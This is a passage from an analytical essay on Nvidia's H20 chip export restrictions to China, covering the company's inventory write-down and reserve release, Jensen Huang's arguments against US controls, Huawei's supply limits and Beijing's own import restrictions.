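Within two months, Nvidia had sold about $650 million of "unrestricted" H20 chips to a customer outside China, according to its results for the quarter to 27 July (Nvidia, 2025). It reported no H20 sales to customers based in China and did not name the buyer. The licence requirement also covered foreign branches and subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so "unrestricted" suggests that the buyer had no Chinese parent. The sale equalled 14% of Nvidia's H20 revenue between January and April, which shows there was at least some demand outside China.

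The sale also allowed Nvidia to release $180 million of its reserves. Nvidia still had the chips after making the provision. When a company sells goods it has already written off, it books the revenue but not the same cost again, so its profit is unusually high. The $180 million was therefore a reduction in costs, although Fortune (2025) described it as an addition to revenue. The revenue from the sale was $650 million. The release raised Nvidia's adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 72.3% to 72.7%. It also raised adjusted earnings per share from $1.04 to $1.05, according to Finance Middle East (2025).

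These two numbers also provide a rough check on Huang's $15 billion. If Nvidia had fully written off all the chips in this sale, their cost was about 28% of their selling price (180 ÷ 650). At that ratio, the stock and components behind the $4.5 billion charge would have supported around $16 billion of sales. That is much closer to $15 billion than to $10.5 billion, which supports the view that Huang was counting lost orders beyond July. The check is not conclusive, because Nvidia may have charged a different price outside China. Also, if it had written off only some of the chips, the true cost was higher than 28% and the implied sales were lower.

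The release recovered only 4% of the H20 charge, and Nvidia has reported little H20 revenue since. After the government began granting licences, H20 sales brought in about $50 million in the quarter to 26 October 2025, according to a summary of Nvidia's November earnings call. At $12,000 each, that is about 4,000 chips. Before the licence requirement, the company had expected to sell 160 times as much in a single quarter.

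Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which ended on 26 April 2026, records no shipments of Hopper data-centre products to China, compared with $4.6 billion a year earlier. It mentions the H20 charge to explain why the previous year's margin was so low. For the following quarter, Nvidia (2026) reported that Hopper shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue, and linked them to its H200 licences.

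Nvidia also booked a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of fiscal 2027 for H200 inventory and purchase obligations. It had US export licences, but they did not prevent the loss once Beijing restricted the sales.

Nvidia does not say how much of the original H20 stock it still holds. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it released $280 million of reserves across all products. Even if all of that had come from H20s, it would have recovered only another 6% of the charge. Kress and Huang were wrong that nobody outside China would buy the chip, but the buyer Nvidia found took only a small part of what it had written off.

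## Huang's public reaction and how his arguments hold up

Huang publicly attacked US chip controls for more than a year after the April 2025 notice. He argued that they deprived the United States of a huge market and helped China's chipmakers replace American ones. Chinese companies have since taken most of the business Nvidia lost. But they still cannot make enough chips, and Beijing's own restrictions are part of the reason Nvidia has not won the market back.

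### From Beijing to the May earnings call

Huang arrived in Beijing on 17 April 2025, two days after Nvidia disclosed the licence requirement. A Chinese trade group had invited him, according to *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China* (Tam and Tam, 2025). He met both the group's head and Vice Premier He Lifeng, and the *Financial Times* reported that he also met DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The Chinese state media outlet CGTN reported in *NVIDIA CEO visits Beijing, reaffirms commitment to China cooperation* (2025) that Huang said tighter US controls had significantly affected Nvidia's business. He is conciliatory in the direct quotations in RTHK's *Nvidia CEO in Beijing as US tech curbs threaten sales* (2025), where he promises products "that are compliant with the regulations" and does not attack the policy.

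Huang was blunter in May, telling CNBC on 6 May that staying out of China would be "a tremendous loss", according to Fortune (2025). In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025), recorded on 19 May at the Computex trade show in Taiwan, he called the H20 ban "deeply painful" and said anyone who thought it would stop China from doing AI was "deeply uninformed". He also said that no company had ever written off as much inventory, and gave the figure as $5.5 billion, but inventory accounted for only $1.9 billion of the final charge. At a press session during the show, transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), he said he was not upset at the policy but thought it was wrong.

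Huang directed most of this criticism at the controls that began under President Biden, although the Trump administration had restricted the H20. He praised Trump for withdrawing Biden's "AI diffusion rule", which would have restricted chip exports to many more countries. On the earnings call of 28 May, he told investors that US policy assumed China could not make AI chips, and he called that assumption "clearly wrong". An analyst then asked whether Trump might allow a replacement for the H20. "The president has a plan. He has a vision. And I trust him," Huang replied, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang decries US export curbs*. Fortune (2025) compared his performance on the call to gymnastics. Only the administration could lift the licence requirement, so he had good reason to avoid criticising Trump.

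Huang also told investors, "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply." He had been more precise at Computex, where he said Nvidia did not know how to degrade Hopper and still have a useful product. The obstacle was commercial. To meet the memory limit that Intel described to its clients, Nvidia would have had to cut the H20's memory bandwidth by 65%, which would have lowered the chip's top speed on a 70-billion-parameter model from about 57 tokens a second to 20. Nvidia turned instead to the newer RTX6000D.

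### The $50 billion market

Huang's case combines claims that need different kinds of evidence.

| Huang's claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| A $50 billion Chinese market is closed to US firms | A fact about access in May 2025, joined to a forecast of the market's size |
| China will have AI with or without US chips | True already, but it leaves open how much AI and how soon |
| Controls protect and strengthen Chinese chipmakers | A claim about cause and effect |
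| Half the world's AI researchers are in China, and the platform that wins developers wins globally | A statistic given without a source, then a prediction |

Huang was inconsistent about when the China market would be worth $50 billion. On 6 May he said it would probably reach that size in "the next couple or three years". At Computex, he gave $50 billion as the current annual figure in one conversation and as a guess for the following year in another. On the 28 May call he said that "the $50 billion China market is effectively closed to US industry", as though it already existed. Kress had given investors the accurate version minutes earlier, when she said the company believed the market "will grow to nearly $50 billion".

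As a forecast, a $50 billion market within a year or two was plausible. Nvidia had planned about $15 billion of H20 sales for the first half of its fiscal year, or $30 billion at an annual rate, although some customers may have been stockpiling. Sales by Huawei and smaller suppliers would have added to that.

The same figures cast doubt on Huang's claim at Computex that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years. If $30 billion was half the market, Nvidia's competitors must have been selling another $30 billion a year. The highest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 output that McGuire cites is 400,000 AI chips, which would bring in about $7 billion at the $17,000 price of the older Ascend 910B. The newer 910C may have cost more, and Huawei was not the only Chinese supplier, but Nvidia's share was probably still well above half.

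Huang presented Nvidia's loss as America's too, citing jobs and about $3 billion in lost taxes. IFP had already argued in April that Nvidia was short of manufacturing capacity, not customers, so the capacity used for H20s could make chips for American buyers instead. This argument does not apply to finished H20s, most of which Nvidia could not sell elsewhere, but it is a good one about future production, and Nvidia's later results are consistent with it. Its revenue for the quarter to 26 April 2026 rose 85% to $81.6 billion, with no Hopper shipments to China, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO says it has basically handed Chinas AI chip market*.

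### Whether inference chips help China develop AI

Huang was right that China already had AI, and he pointed to DeepSeek and to Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. But he also said that "DeepSeek was built on Nvidia", so its success doesn't show what Chinese researchers could do without American chips. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Supporters of controls need to show only that China would have less AI, or get it later, without the H20.

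IFP's case rests partly on scale. The 1.3 million H20s on order would have more than doubled China's stock of the chip. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, a guest post for the newsletter ChinaTalk, shares IFP's points about reasoning models and synthetic training data, and adds two more reasons why inference capacity matters for developing AI:

- AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, need inference at every step.
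- Automated research systems can try more ideas in parallel when more chips are available, so a small early advantage could compound.

Somala also argued for acting early, because controls take one to two years to have their full effect. Buyers keep using the chips they already have, and inference chips stay useful longer than training chips.

Some of this evidence weakens the case for a ban. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old can deliver 60–70% of current inference performance, and China had large stocks of older Nvidia chips. Restricting the H20 could slow the growth of China's inference capacity but not remove the capacity it already had. Somala also calculates that a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would more than make up for having one-fifteenth as much hardware. This holds only if American developers cannot adopt the same methods, but DeepSeek releases its models openly.

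In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht sets out the best argument he can find for selling the chip, though he does not fully endorse it. Since 2022, he argues, US controls had aimed to stop China from developing the most advanced AI, not from deploying AI across its economy. A company with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, so selling the chip was consistent with that aim. Beijing's economic plans depend on widespread use of AI, and it could see a ban on inference chips as an attack on Chinese growth. It might retaliate by restricting exports of rare materials, starting a state-run AI programme or hastening its plans for Taiwan. The United States, already ahead, would have little to gain from provoking Beijing.

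Somala and IFP have the better argument on the technical question. Even Leicht accepts that H20s can improve existing models and free other chips for training. His point about retaliation is harder to dismiss, since it depends on how Beijing sees the policy rather than on what the chip can do. Lutnick linked the July 2025 reversal to rare-earth magnets, which suggests that China had leverage, but not that the H20 restriction had led China to use it.

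### Whether Huawei could fill the gap

Huang predicted at Computex that Chinese buyers would get more chips from Huawei and others, and make up for lower quality by using more of them. IFP considered the H20 far better at inference than anything Chinese companies sold. It estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910C had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and treated the H20 as faster than the H100.

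That ranking is right only under light load. In the published tests of busy services, H100 servers processed three to four times as many tokens as H20 servers. A chip with 60% of the H100's performance would therefore process roughly twice as many tokens as an H20. The test conditions favoured the H100, so the 910C's advantage over the H20 is probably smaller, but the 910C was at least a serious alternative.

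Huawei's difficulty was quantity. The estimates of its 2025 output that McGuire cites range from 200,000 to 400,000 chips. Taking the highest, Huawei's output compares with the pending H20 orders as follows:

- In computing power, 1.3 million H20s equal about 195,000 H100s, and 400,000 910Cs at 60% of an H100 equal about 240,000.
- In memory bandwidth, 1.3 million H20s equal about 1.55 million H100s. Huawei's chips would supply only about a quarter of that, even if each one matched an H100.

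Huawei could have sold those chips whether or not the United States restricted the H20. Chinese companies could replace the missing H20s only with additional chips, and Huawei could make few of them in 2025. So the restriction probably reduced the computing power available in China in the short run.

By 2026 Chinese chipmakers had won the customers in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two companies were on course to dominate China's AI server market. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected Chinese chips to reach that 90% share. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report relaying *The Register*. Huawei acknowledged that figures for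 Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Higher sales would also be weak evidence of Ascend's quality, because both the US and Chinese governments restrict Nvidia's sales in China.

Supply remained Huawei's problem. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported in September that the company was bringing forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters but admitted that it could not meet demand. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, reported that the chip would go on sale in 2027 and that Huawei still trailed Nvidia's best.

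McGuire had written in December 2025 that Huawei would have nothing more powerful than the H200 until the 960 arrived in late 2027. If Huawei keeps to the new schedule, that was too pessimistic by about nine months. His forecast of total output leaves far more room for error. Even on his high assumptions for Huawei, the gap with Nvidia widens:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
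| Their computing power as a share of Nvidia's output | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The share falls even though Huawei's output grows fivefold, because McGuire expects Nvidia to make more chips and much more powerful ones. The comparison leaves out Cambricon and other Chinese makers, as well as the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. But Chinese production would have to be many times McGuire's high estimate to come close to Nvidia's.

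### Washington's controls and Beijing's

Huang blamed US policy for all of Nvidia's decline in China. In October 2025 he said that the company had gone from 95% of the market to none, and that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). After Nvidia's results in May 2026, he told CNBC that Nvidia had basically handed the market to Huawei. The Standard quotes him as saying, "We've evacuated that market."

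The dates do not fit that account well. By Huang's own figures, Nvidia had lost nearly half the market by May 2025, weeks after the H20 notice, so earlier controls and Chinese competition must explain most of that fall. US policy alone kept the H20 out of China from April to July 2025, but after that Beijing's restrictions also held back sales, first of the H20 and then of the H200.

Huang could reply that Washington provoked Beijing. Geopolitechs' *China's Mixed Reactions to the H20 Ban Lift* offers some support for this. It says US officials basically admitted that they allowed the H20 because it was a downgraded chip and they wanted to hold Huawei back. A Chinese official who heard that would have had an obvious reason to steer customers towards Huawei. Leicht also attributes Beijing's warnings about the H20, and its ban on the RTX6000D, to Washington's changes of course.

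McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. That explanation now looks weaker, because the United States approved the much more powerful H200 and Beijing still held back imports. Beijing may be holding out for even better chips, but more likely it accepts a shortage of computing power to guarantee customers for its own chipmakers.

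If so, Huang was right that shutting out Nvidia helps Huawei, but wrong to suggest that Washington could reverse this by itself. US controls since 2022 had already given Chinese companies a strong reason to find domestic suppliers. The H20 licence requirement strengthened that reason, but it cannot explain much of Huawei's lead in late 2026.

### The contest for developers

Huang's most ambitious argument was about software. Developers write programs for Nvidia chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform. As more of the chips are used, more developers write software for them, which makes the chips more useful to other buyers. If Chinese researchers have to build their models on Huawei chips instead, he argued, the models will run best on those chips, and other countries that adopt the models will buy the chips too.

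Huang supported this by claiming that half of the world's AI researchers are in China, but he used the number inconsistently. He told Stratechery that half of them "are Chinese", and added that many researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind come from China. Those researchers do not work on a Chinese platform. China clearly has a very large share of AI talent, but if half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, including those working abroad, the share based in China must be lower.

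Huang restated his case in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026, seven months before Nvidia announced his resignation as chief executive. Patel brought up Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from public release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Patel argued that with more computing power, American companies could reach such capabilities first and repair the flaws before others exploited them, and that selling chips to China would shorten that lead.

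Huang replied that China already had enough computing power to train such a model. He said it had plenty of energy, so it could combine larger numbers of less advanced chips. He described chips made with China's 7-nanometre process as "essentially Hopper". According to McGuire, the last 7-nanometre Nvidia chip was the A100 from 2020, the generation before Hopper. The comparison is fairer for performance, since Huawei's 910C comes close to the H100 on paper.

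Other things Huang said in the interview weakened his position. He agreed that Nvidia's chips were better than Huawei's. He also said that the United States had 100 times more computing power than anywhere else, while Patel had cited a tenfold gap. Huang was probably speaking loosely, but an advantage anywhere near that size would suggest that controls were working.

Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's in China if Chinese companies would achieve the same results without them. Huang answered that customers take the best option available. This explains why they buy Huawei's chips when they can't get Nvidia's, but not why they would make equal progress with Huawei's. Huang said Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, which would also help Chinese developers work faster.

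The most persuasive part of Huang's case is about software. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang said that moving between them takes a lot of work. Both are right, and the work matters most to smaller users. A leading laboratory can pay engineers to adapt its models, but a company in the Middle East that downloads a free Chinese model will probably want hardware that already runs the model well.

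The argument also depends on China having chips to export. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence of any large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. Huawei has since been exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times, but is still struggling to supply customers at home. Leicht considers it a weighty argument against exports that each H20 sold in China could free a Huawei chip for sale abroad. Nvidia might then face more competition outside China.

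The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls Huang an "unreliable narrator" promoting his company's interests. That interest does not make his arguments wrong, but it shows in how he weighed them. When Patel asked him to acknowledge that extra computing power for China could have a downside, Huang answered with the downside of losing the market. Elsewhere in the interview, he said "So what?" after accepting that exports would give China more computing power.
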